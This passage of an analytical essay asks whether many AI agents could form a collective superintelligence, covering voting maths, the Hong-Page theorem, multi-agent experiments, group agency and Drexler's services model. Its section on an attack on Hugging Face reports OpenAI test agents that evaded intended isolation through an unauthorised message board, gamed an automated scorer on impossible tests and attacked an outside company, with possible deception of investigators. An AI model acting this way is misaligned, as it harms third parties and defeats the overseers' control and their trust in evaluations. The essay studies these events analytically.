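If 90% of the work can be divided among workers, 1,000 workers finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times as fast as one worker. A million workers would still be less than 10 times as fast, because the 10% that cannot be divided takes just as long. The formula ignores the time workers spend communicating, so real groups do worse.

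Faster workers do not face this ceiling. If each of the 1,000 workers also thinks 100 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of about 991. The DeepMind researchers' claim therefore depends heavily on the speed of the copies. A million copies at human speed would be much more like a very large corporation, and just as limited on work that cannot be divided.

Numbers can also make judgements more accurate. Suppose 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

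$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges who answer correctly, and the sum covers every case in which at least 51 do. The majority is right about 98% of the time, even though each judge is mediocre. But if the judges are identical copies that always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

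Real AI systems probably fall between these cases. If the judges all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right about 79% of the time. A large majority among copies of the same model may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. Independence also helps only if the judges are better than chance. If independent judges were each right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

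A group can also generate many ideas and keep the best. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 independent ideas averages about 138. The best of 10,000 averages about 158, so making the group 100 times larger adds only about 20 points. Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. This is easy if the idea is a proof that a computer can check and much harder if it is a business strategy.

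### Diversity and the Hong-Page theorem

The judges benefit from making different mistakes, and groups can also benefit from other differences in how their members think. The best-known formal result on this is a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, each problem solver starts from a proposed solution and improves it until the solver can improve it no further. Another solver then continues from there. This toy case has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and two solvers, Ana and Ben.

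| Starting value | Ana alone | Ben alone | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |

Ana is a better solver than Ben, but ten copies of Ana would still average 3.5 because they would all get stuck at the same point, 2. Ana and Ben together always reach 4 because each can move on from any point where the other gets stuck.

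The theorem generalises this. It assumes that there are finitely many kinds of solver, that one kind is best on average, and that no kind always finds the best solution. It also assumes that whenever a solution is not the best, at least one kind can improve on it. Under these conditions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a sufficiently large pool.

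In the proof, the top performers in a big enough pool are all copies of the single best kind of solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. A big enough random group contains every kind, so some member can always improve the solution until it is the best one.

The proof also shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. The "expert" group consists of copies of the best solver, while the random group includes that solver along with all the others. The theorem therefore shows that a complete set of solvers beats many copies of one, but not that a varied group of weak solvers beats a varied group of strong ones, which is the choice people usually face. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem in 2014 for having little mathematical content and for not supporting the broad conclusions people draw from it.

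Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, use the theorem to argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of AI agents. They argue that the theorem depends on the structure of hard problems, not on anything peculiar to humans, so it should hold for AIs too. I agree that nothing in the proof requires human solvers. But the theorem assumes that no single solver always finds the best solution, so it can't show that a diverse team would beat a superintelligence that always does. It also gives no reason to expect copies of one model with different instructions to get stuck in different places.

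Singer and Garzino Demo also give arguments that don't depend on the theorem. One is that a single researcher can rarely be both very cautious and very speculative, whereas a community can include people of each kind. Another draws on the history of peptic ulcers. For decades, most researchers thought excess stomach acid caused them, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, which turned out to be right. This is good evidence that variety helps human science. The advantage of separate agents is less clear for AI, because a single AI system might be able to pursue several approaches in turn or in parallel.

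### Experiments with groups of AI agents

A group of AI agents can look better than a single agent just because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by giving every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents talking to each other as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and software engineering.

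The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, agents under a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, peer-to-peer groups did 9.2% better. On planning, where each step constrains the next, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so an 80.8% improvement could mean going from 20 correct answers in 100 to about 36.

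Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, groups will become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve, although people may then turn to harder tasks. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. The researchers' statistical model picked the best way to organise the agents for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is much better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores.

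The agents in those experiments had received no special training to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as an organisation. One copy served as chief executive and could hire up to eight others, which shared files and a message board. Every member received the same reward, based on the group's result, and a deadline encouraged them to work in parallel.

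On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as an organisation with eight hires. Most of the benefit came from doing more thinking in total. A single agent allowed to produce as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the organisation's average gain. Choosing the best of eight independent attempts also gave similar average scores.

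The organisations' clearest advantage was speed. By the researchers' calculations, they reached those scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts. For a group of nine, Amdahl's law gives a threefold speed-up when 75% of the work can be split among its members. The organisations did not help with coding.

Models also seem to have to learn to work together. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of organisation, each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did alone. During training, the share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. Every agent could read everything its teammates had written, but the organisations still developed layers to manage the burden of communication. This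 is some evidence against the idea that copies will need less hierarchy. But these agents were far less capable than an AGI, which might be better at using so much information.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for single agents to do well. It compares one agent with groups that have the same number of tokens for thinking, on questions whose answers require combining several facts. The single agent matched or beat the groups. The explanation uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If $X$ is the answer, $Y$ is everything an agent has read and $Z$ is the message it writes from $Y$ for a colleague, then

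$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An agent that reads everything itself avoids this loss. It may not be able to, however, if the material is too long for its context window or if it makes poor use of what it reads, and those are the situations in which DeepMind's researchers expect groups to help.

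It is also hard to compare one agent cleanly with many, because a single agent with a large token budget may get some of the benefits of a group without having to send messages. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, can generate objections to its own ideas and switch between points of view.

Long efforts by single agents have their own limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures how four agent systems improve as their budget grows from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. It compares them with independent sampling, which means making many separate attempts and keeping the best. If one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to have made the best one. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so independent sampling gains 400 points with each tenfold increase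 in budget.

The agents improved throughout, but eventually each tenfold increase in tokens added at most a fixed number of points. After that, an agent that builds on its earlier work has no lasting advantage over one that keeps starting again, so it can make sense to split the budget among several parallel attempts. The agents don't necessarily need to talk to each other.

Other researchers have looked for the best group size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Larger groups used more tokens per agent as coordination took up more of the work. Token use doesn't measure quality, so this result doesn't show that eight agents built the best software. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for the performance of AI research agents to runs with one, two, four and eight subagents over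 72 hours. In the formula, extra agents help less when there is already plenty of time. The researchers chose a formula with that property in advance, so a good fit supports the assumption but doesn't show that it would hold for thousands of agents.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyzes the same choice theoretically, comparing one agent that gets the whole budget with many that share it. The result depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with extra computation, which can differ between budget ranges. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2026 study by Ord among recent work on the tradeoff between elapsed time and total tokens when agents are added. The experiments above suggest that adding agents is often worthwhile when time is short, but they give much less support to the idea that groups can do things that a single agent with the same budget cannot.

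Most of these experiments involve ten agents or fewer. The DeepMind pathway involves millions of AGIs, and we can't extrapolate confidently across such a large gap in numbers and ability.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

The largest reported case is in mathematics. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI used around 10,000 concurrent agents in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. *From AGI to ASI* describes OpenAI's result as a proof that this can happen when an external force acts on the fluid.

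In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The Navier–Stokes result should count as a claim until mathematicians outside OpenAI confirm it.

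If the proof is right, a system of many agents has proved something that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But we can't tell from the number of agents how much the group contributed. One agent with the same total computation might have found the proof eventually, as the token-matched comparisons suggest, or the model might have been good enough for a much smaller group to succeed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model on similar problems, varying the number of agents while keeping the total computation the same.

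Mathematics is also unusually well suited to large groups of agents. A proof often divides into lemmas that different agents can attempt, and formal checking lets the group discard thousands of bad attempts with little effort. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that such groups would succeed in domains such as politics or business strategy, where no one can check answers as reliably.

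### Whether a collective superintelligence already exists

A 2026 paper published by RAND, an American research institution, argues that "a distributed superintelligence is already here" because AI models and agents, as they multiply and coordinate, collectively achieve "capabilities that no single model possesses".

That standard is very easy to meet because it compares the group only with its own members, not with humans. A translation program and a program that reads handwriting can together translate a handwritten letter, which neither can do alone, but nobody would call the pair superintelligent. A capability that no single model has could still be one that an ordinary company has had for decades. Showing that today's AI systems meet Bostrom's standard would require evidence that together they vastly outperform every cognitive system of the early twenty-first century across many general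 domains.

The RAND author also argues that AI's power comes from amplifying ordinary intelligence with the advantages of machines, such as speed, memory, low cost and ease of copying. This is a good reason to think AI could have very large effects without being superintelligent. It also supports the paper's main recommendation, that governments should pay attention to the millions of models and agents already in use as well as to a few leading laboratories. That recommendation is reasonable whether or not those systems are called a superintelligence.

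E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that regulates itself, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). This makes sense if the comparison is with one person, since even an ancient city could do things that none of its inhabitants could do alone. But if superintelligence is that old, the spread of AI agents can't have created it.

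## When many AI systems count as one agent

Weyl and the RAND author both count a vast collection as one superintelligence. Someone else could count the same collection as millions of separate, lesser systems, even though the computers would be doing exactly the same thing. For example, each of the million copies described earlier is about as capable as a typical person, so none is anywhere near superintelligent on its own. If the copies are counted as one system, that system does at least a million years of work every year, which might count as superintelligence under some definitions.

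Whether a world is multipolar can also depend on how we count agents, since a million copies of an AI system might be a single power or a million rivals. Kalesha Bullard points out in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* that people typically define AGI in terms of individual agency, although much of the agency in biology comes from collectives.

This will matter more as computing power grows. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Each AI system running today could then have more copies than there are people.

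### Group agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right, over and above their members. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives three conditions for being an agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
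- It can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

An airline that forecasts more demand for a route, wants more profit and adds flights seems to meet all three. Theorists often check cases like this by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". They treat the thing as if it had beliefs and goals and see whether this predicts its behaviour well. It does for people and complex animals but not for volcanoes.

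List also argues that group agents are real and not just a figure of speech. The first premise is that we cannot make sense of what some collectives do without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model firms as rational agents that maximise profit, and a firm may fit that model better than any human does. The second premise is that if we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. So we have a provisional reason to think these collectives really are agents.

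The first premise depends on how much the observer knows. Someone who had read every email in a company might explain its decisions through the people who made them, while a competitor would have to explain them through the company's goals. The operator of a group of AI agents may have a complete record of their messages, and so could in principle explain the group's behavior through the individual agents. But nobody can follow millions of messages unaided, so attributing goals to the group may still be the only workable way to explain what it does.

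List does not count every cooperating group as an agent. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent. Neither are workers on strike or villagers who provide something they all need, because although they coordinate, the individuals are still the agents. The members of a group agent can disagree deeply about its aims, as long as we still need the group's own beliefs and goals to explain what it does. Even perfect cooperation among AIs would therefore not be enough to make them one agent, and constant disagreement would not rule it out.

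In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's account with psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals synchronise their intentions. If synchronised individuals can explain everything a company does, there is no need to count the company as a further agent.

### The discursive dilemma

A group agent must be able to form judgments as a group. *Collective Wisdom* argues that this requires an organisational structure, such as a voting procedure or a set of rules for deliberation. Taking a majority vote on each question can produce inconsistent group judgments, even when each member's own judgments are consistent.

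Suppose three AI agents run a drug company. They vote on whether a new drug is safe (p), whether it is effective (q), and whether it is both (p and q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is that the drug is safe, that it is effective, and that it is not both safe and effective. List describes the same pattern in a three-judge court, and credits Pettit with arguing that any group may face this "discursive dilemma" when it forms collective judgments.

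A group with these views can lose money whatever the truth is. Suppose it is almost certain of each majority verdict. It would pay £99 for a ticket worth £100 if the drug is safe, and £99 for a ticket worth £100 if the drug works. It would also sell, for £1, a ticket that pays the buyer £100 if the drug is safe and works. The group has then spent £197. If the drug is safe and works, the group collects £200 and pays out £100, so it loses £97. If only one is true, it collects £100 and pays out nothing, so it also loses £97. If neither is true, it loses the whole £197. No individual member would have agreed to all three bets.

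The problem need not be rare. If three agents each judge p and q by tossing coins, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets of judgments. Six of these (about 9%), the three rows above in any order, produce the inconsistency. For very large groups, the share approaches 25%. Real judgments aren't coin tosses, but the example shows that adding members does not solve the problem.

Copies that always give the same answer never face the dilemma. Differences between judges made the majority more accurate in the earlier example, but they can also make it harder for a group to have one consistent view.

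The company could avoid the inconsistency in several ways. It could vote on p and q separately and infer "p and q" from the results, but then it would conclude that the drug is both safe and effective even though two of its three agents disagree. It could vote only on "p and q", but then it would have no view about what is wrong with the drug. It could require unanimity, but then it would have no view on any of the three questions. Or it could let one agent decide everything, but then the company's beliefs would just be that agent's.

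So to act as one agent, a group needs more than a majority vote on each question. It needs a way to keep its answers consistent, such as a coordinator that checks each new decision against earlier ones. The group may then reach a view that most of its members reject, which is a good reason to treat that view as the group's own belief rather than a summary of theirs.

### Tests of unity

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, uses "superagent" for an agent made up of other agents, such as a corporation made up of departments. He says he does not yet have a satisfactory account of what distinguishes a real superagent from a group of agents. In practice he uses Dennett's test, which asks whether it helps to model the collective as an agent.

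Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that would do for these hierarchies what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. It would represent a company and its employees as the same type of object, each with beliefs and goals. It would also describe conflicts between the levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. He adds that a superagent need not be powerful. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has only a little agency. A group can therefore be one agent without being a superintelligence.

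Dennett's test may not always give a single answer. *A phylogeny of agents* describes a fully automated firm that we could model as a market, as a system that makes predictions, or as a single agent that maximises something. If each model is best for a different purpose, the number of agents depends partly on what we are trying to explain.

In a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and compared the question to deciding which icy lumps in space are planets. He proposed two tests. Under the first, systems are separate agents if they have different ultimate goals and so treat each other as players in a game, where one might randomise its actions to stop another from predicting them. Under the second, two sets of computers are separate agents if both would still pursue goals after every cable between them was cut. A million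 cooperative copies could be one agent by the first test but many by the second, because each half would keep working after the cut.

More specific tests are easier to apply. The table gives the results of five such tests for a million copies of one model under one operator, for a company's fleet of different agents for sales, purchasing and accounts, and for the agents of rival firms that trade with each other.

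| Test | Copies | One company's fleet | Rival firms' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Only if their instructions give them the same aim | Partly, because departments have their own targets | No |
| Shared memory | What they learned in training, and more if they are linked | Whatever the company lets them share | Only public information, such as prices |
| Common control | Yes, by the operator | Yes, by the company | No, except through the law |
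| Consistent action | Only if they are well coordinated | Mostly, if the company is well run | No |
| Can be directed at a chosen task | Yes | Yes, within its range of skills | Only in small part |

Identical copies of an AI system can have opposite goals. A landlord and a tenant might each use a copy of the same model to negotiate a lease. Even identical instructions can put copies in conflict. If two copies play chess against each other and both are told to win, they pursue different outcomes. Copies share a goal in the relevant sense only if they pursue the same outcome.

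Shared memory is a weaker test of whether many systems count as one agent. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge from training but diverge as they read different things and work on different problems. Pooling what they learn would make them more alike, but systems with the same information can still have opposing goals.

Common control of many AI systems is better evidence of who holds power than of how many agents there are. A farmer may control a hundred tractors without the tractors forming an agent. Similarly, an operator who firmly controls a million copies of an AI system is a single power, whether we count the copies as one agent or a million.

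Of the five, consistent action is the closest to List's conditions. A company's fleet would not be acting consistently if its purchasing agent kept buying parts for a product that another agent had cancelled. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo compares a group of AGIs with a single AGI that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group. He thinks the group would probably be less goal-directed because its members' goals may conflict, although competition between them could make it more so. The single AGI's parts would probably work together more efficiently. But they would also fit together more rigidly, because one training process shaped them all, whereas the group could redesign its structure.

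Ngo also argues that a group may be harder to direct towards new goals than a single AGI. Developers can train a single AGI on a new objective, but in a group it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. An agent that starts learning a useful skill may disrupt the others at first, and the fall in their shared reward then trains it to stop. Zarov and colleagues successfully trained small organisations with a shared reward, so this difficulty can sometimes be overcome, but it could be much worse with thousands of members.

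A competitive market can have great total capability and still fail the test of direction. Suppose a thousand rival firms each run a thousand agents, for a total of one million, the same as the number of copies. If every agent works at human speed, each population does a million person-years of work in a year, five times the 200,000 that the experts in DeepMind's threshold would spend on one problem. The operator of the copies can put all of them to work on one problem, such as designing a vaccine. A customer who accounts for 1% of spending in the market can hire only about 10,000 agents, who would do a twentieth of the experts' work in a year. The customer would probably get even fewer, because such a large order would raise prices.

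The market doesn't seem to meet List's second condition either. Its prices carry information about the world, a little like beliefs, but the market as a whole isn't trying to bring about any outcome. We can explain what happens in it through the firms' goals.

A group counts as one agent if something inside or outside it can concentrate the group's effort on one task. Governments can direct part of an economy with taxes, prizes or wartime orders, so a market passes this test to some degree. A superintelligence that ignored every human instruction would still be one agent if it could put all its effort into a task it had chosen.

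### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

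OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they shared over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these users joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

The rest did not necessarily refuse. Most of them probably never found the board, and most of the 500 were probably active on it at other times. Of the 533 agents using the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues do report that one agent declined because it considered the activity malicious.

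About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public. Being copies of the same model was neither necessary nor enough for agents to cooperate, since copies of the two models worked together while many other copies of the same models worked alone. To cooperate, the agents had to be able to communicate.

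The agents also had a common aim. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tests, many of which were impossible, and their aim was to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. On List's account, a common aim alone would not make the agents a group agent, just as it does not make striking workers one, because each agent could have been seeking a pass for itself.

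But some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. One agent still had a very large budget and was reluctant to end its run for an experiment, but others urged it on and it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational". Another abandoned a risky experiment because the danger to its own test outweighed the likely benefit. The agents were weighing the group's interests against their own, which suggests they were separate agents whose goals only partly overlapped.

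The group was quite good at directing its members, and could redirect a lot of effort without a permanent leader. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this one. It had taken over from the agent that started the board, which had the same test but less budget left and handed over its notes. Other agents took the lead in coordinating the attack, and hundreds switched to working on it within hours.

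Its actions were less consistent. The agents developed rules about who owned a piece of shared work and when others could veto a change. When one owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored a missing file. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. Some agents ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 posted cryptographic keys so that others could verify who wrote their messages.

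Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This was partly due to an unusual feature of the tests. Each agent stopped running after it submitted its answer, so only the others could use what the submission revealed.

The agents may have been less organised than they appeared. The investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and caught them making mistakes. They warn that these copies may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and they could not rule out deliberate deception by a model that had itself taken part in the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. A commenter on the forum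 version criticised the terms of access as extremely restrictive. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

Treating the group as an agent explains some of its behaviour. The group wrongly believed that the scorer checked how the agents had found their answers, so it spent days trying to defeat that check. But many individual agents held the same false belief, so we can explain much of this effort without attributing any belief to the group. The division of labour and the sacrifices make a stronger case for group agency. On this evidence, the agents were more like a loose, short-lived organisation than a crowd, but well short of a unitary agent.

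Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators think something outside the group probably shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, perhaps because the group depended on its coordinators, but the loss of so many other agents could explain the fall just as well.

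## Many systems as an alternative to superintelligence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more organised than a crowd, but they never became a single agent. Some writers expect AI as a whole to stay divided in this way however capable it becomes, and they present such a world as an alternative to superintelligence. They give at least four arguments. Specialised services might make a superintelligent agent unnecessary. Intelligence might grow more through societies than through single minds. Diverse teams might make better discoveries than one superintelligent researcher. Rival states might also stop each other from building a superintelligence.

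Some of these are arguments that superintelligence won't be a unitary agent, and others are arguments that no one has a good reason to build such an agent. All of them are compatible with AI greatly exceeding human abilities.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) contrasts three perspectives on AI. The superintelligence perspective, which he associated with Bostrom, centres on agents with general abilities far beyond ours. In the ecology perspective, the world is full of different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and it matters because it changes economies, armies and politics.

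In Dafoe's ecology, AI systems may surpass people at strategically important tasks, alone or with human help. Expecting many systems is therefore no reason to expect their abilities to be modest. Only the general-purpose technology perspective doesn't require superhuman ability, though it allows for the possibility.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over some or most human work without giving one actor control over all the others or overturning the basic structure of the economy. This view is a real alternative to superintelligence, but it depends on how far and how fast AI will advance, and hardly at all on how many AI systems there will be.

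### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the services argument at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service, in his sense, performs a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service, for example, might translate better if it had superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. But if developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only to translate.

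His argument has five steps:

- If AI keeps advancing, it can gradually automate any human task.
- AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing algorithms, benchmarks and chips. AI can therefore gradually automate AI research, and each improvement can speed up the next.
- This research can supply a service that develops new services. Together, the services can then do whatever a general intelligence could do, although no single one of them has to be general.
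- A collection of services need not act as one agent.
- A self-modifying agent with open-ended goals would therefore add little of value, so people have little practical reason to build one.

Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". In his 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

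Drexler argued that superintelligence does not have to be a unitary agent and that there is little incentive to make it one. But he expected services to reach a superintelligent level and thought that automated research could produce the intelligence explosion Good had predicted. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, therefore presents the services model as another way for superintelligence to arise.

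Drexler also limited his claim about incentives. He thought somebody would probably build such agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. He hoped that by then the world would have superintelligent security services able to contain them. His slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and this hope is closer to a prescription.

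#### Whether services stay separate

Drexler gave several reasons why a collection of services need not act as one agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences. Services can also compete or criticise each other's proposals, which is useful to the customer. A customer can consult one service and then its rival, a choice that disappears if we treat them as a single entity. He thought developers could prevent collusion cleanly, for example by using fixed functions, which cannot negotiate.

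The attack on Hugging Face complicates this last point, because hundreds of agents with separate, bounded tasks still worked together. A language model can be a fixed function, meaning its parameters do not change while it runs, and still negotiate if a program keeps feeding it messages.

The case shows that giving systems bounded tasks is not enough to isolate them from one another, and that a leading developer can try to isolate them and fail. It does not refute Drexler, who also wanted developers to control what information each component receives and retains.

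#### Whether services can do everything

The step from many services to general ability assumes that people can divide complex work into services and combine the results. Richard Ngo doubted this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). While writing that review, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the review.

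Ngo allowed that an AGI might consist of modules, but he doubted that modules with roles people had specified, or could even understand, would compete with systems that had learned their own internal structure. If a service didn't have to do a specific, known task, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service. We would then learn nothing from the services model about whether the whole was safe.

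Drexler answers that coordination can itself be a service. Ngo replied that a service able to direct all the others on arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans. If it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. He expected Drexler to divide this service into bounded ones too, and thought they really disagreed about whether the divided version could compete. The experiments described earlier give Ngo some support, because every group of agents that Kim and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent at sequential planning.

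Ngo summed up the problem as a dilemma, since more powerful services are harder to make safe and less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He was still sympathetic to Drexler's forecast about timing, and thought services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

#### Whether people will want agents anyway

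RAND has modelled the economics of two extremes, a "Tool World" where AI only assists people and an "Agent World" where AI works autonomously and can copy itself. Drexler's services fall between them, because a service can be an agent as long as its task is bounded. This middle position matters for the best-known argument that tools will give way to agents, the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, because the essay mainly targets the proposal to keep AI as a pure tool that gives information and leaves every action to people.

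Gwern's argument is partly economic. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading system needs for a decision, making the rest of the process instant would only double the system's speed. A competitor who removed the human could go much faster. People can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, Gwern reports, teams were increasingly winning because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

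In reply to the economic argument, Drexler accepted that competition would push people to hand over tactical decisions, where reaction time matters. But he argued that people have little incentive to give up control of strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and they can evaluate the advice they receive.

How well this works depends on how fast AI carries out the strategy. Suppose a company's board takes a week to approve a plan that takes a year to implement. Removing the board would save about 2% of the total time. If AI could implement the same plan in a day, the board's deliberation would take up seven of the eight days, and a rival without a board would finish eight times as fast. Ngo argued that once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and may end up with one system told to "maximise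 shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can choose not to act when acting would not help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

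This argument depends on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern counts attention mechanisms, which let a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, as agency. Attention mechanisms improve a translation service without giving it any aim beyond the translation. The intelligence argument therefore gives good reason to expect systems that make many choices, but much less reason to expect systems with open-ended goals.

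Open-ended goals may come from the customers instead. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, repeats an example of an AI that receives $100,000 and an instruction to set up a web store and earn $1,000,000. The numerical target bounds the task in a sense, but an owner could easily remove it and ask for as much money as possible. A collection of services might run the store equally well under the owner's direction, but many owners would pay to avoid the work of directing them.

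A tool might even recommend that it be used as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its controller has. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than anything else the controller owns, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out.

Drexler's claim about incentives therefore looks too strong. He gave good reasons to think that nobody needs an open-ended agent to obtain superintelligent capabilities, but people might still buy one for convenience or to get ahead of competitors. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

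#### The forecast and today's market

In 2019 Drexler thought the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine components that each did one thing well. The market has mostly favoured single general models instead, and Singer and Garzino Demo describe an industry organised around them. Developers found that performance improved predictably with more parameters, data and computation, and public benchmarks reward whoever has the best single model. Bryan contrasts general models with traditional machine learning, where each application needed specialised skills, data and training.

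One general model can now translate a letter, review a contract and write a program. A company can often create a new service just by giving the model new instructions. This fits Ngo's prediction that if many services needed similar abilities, building them into one system would be more efficient.

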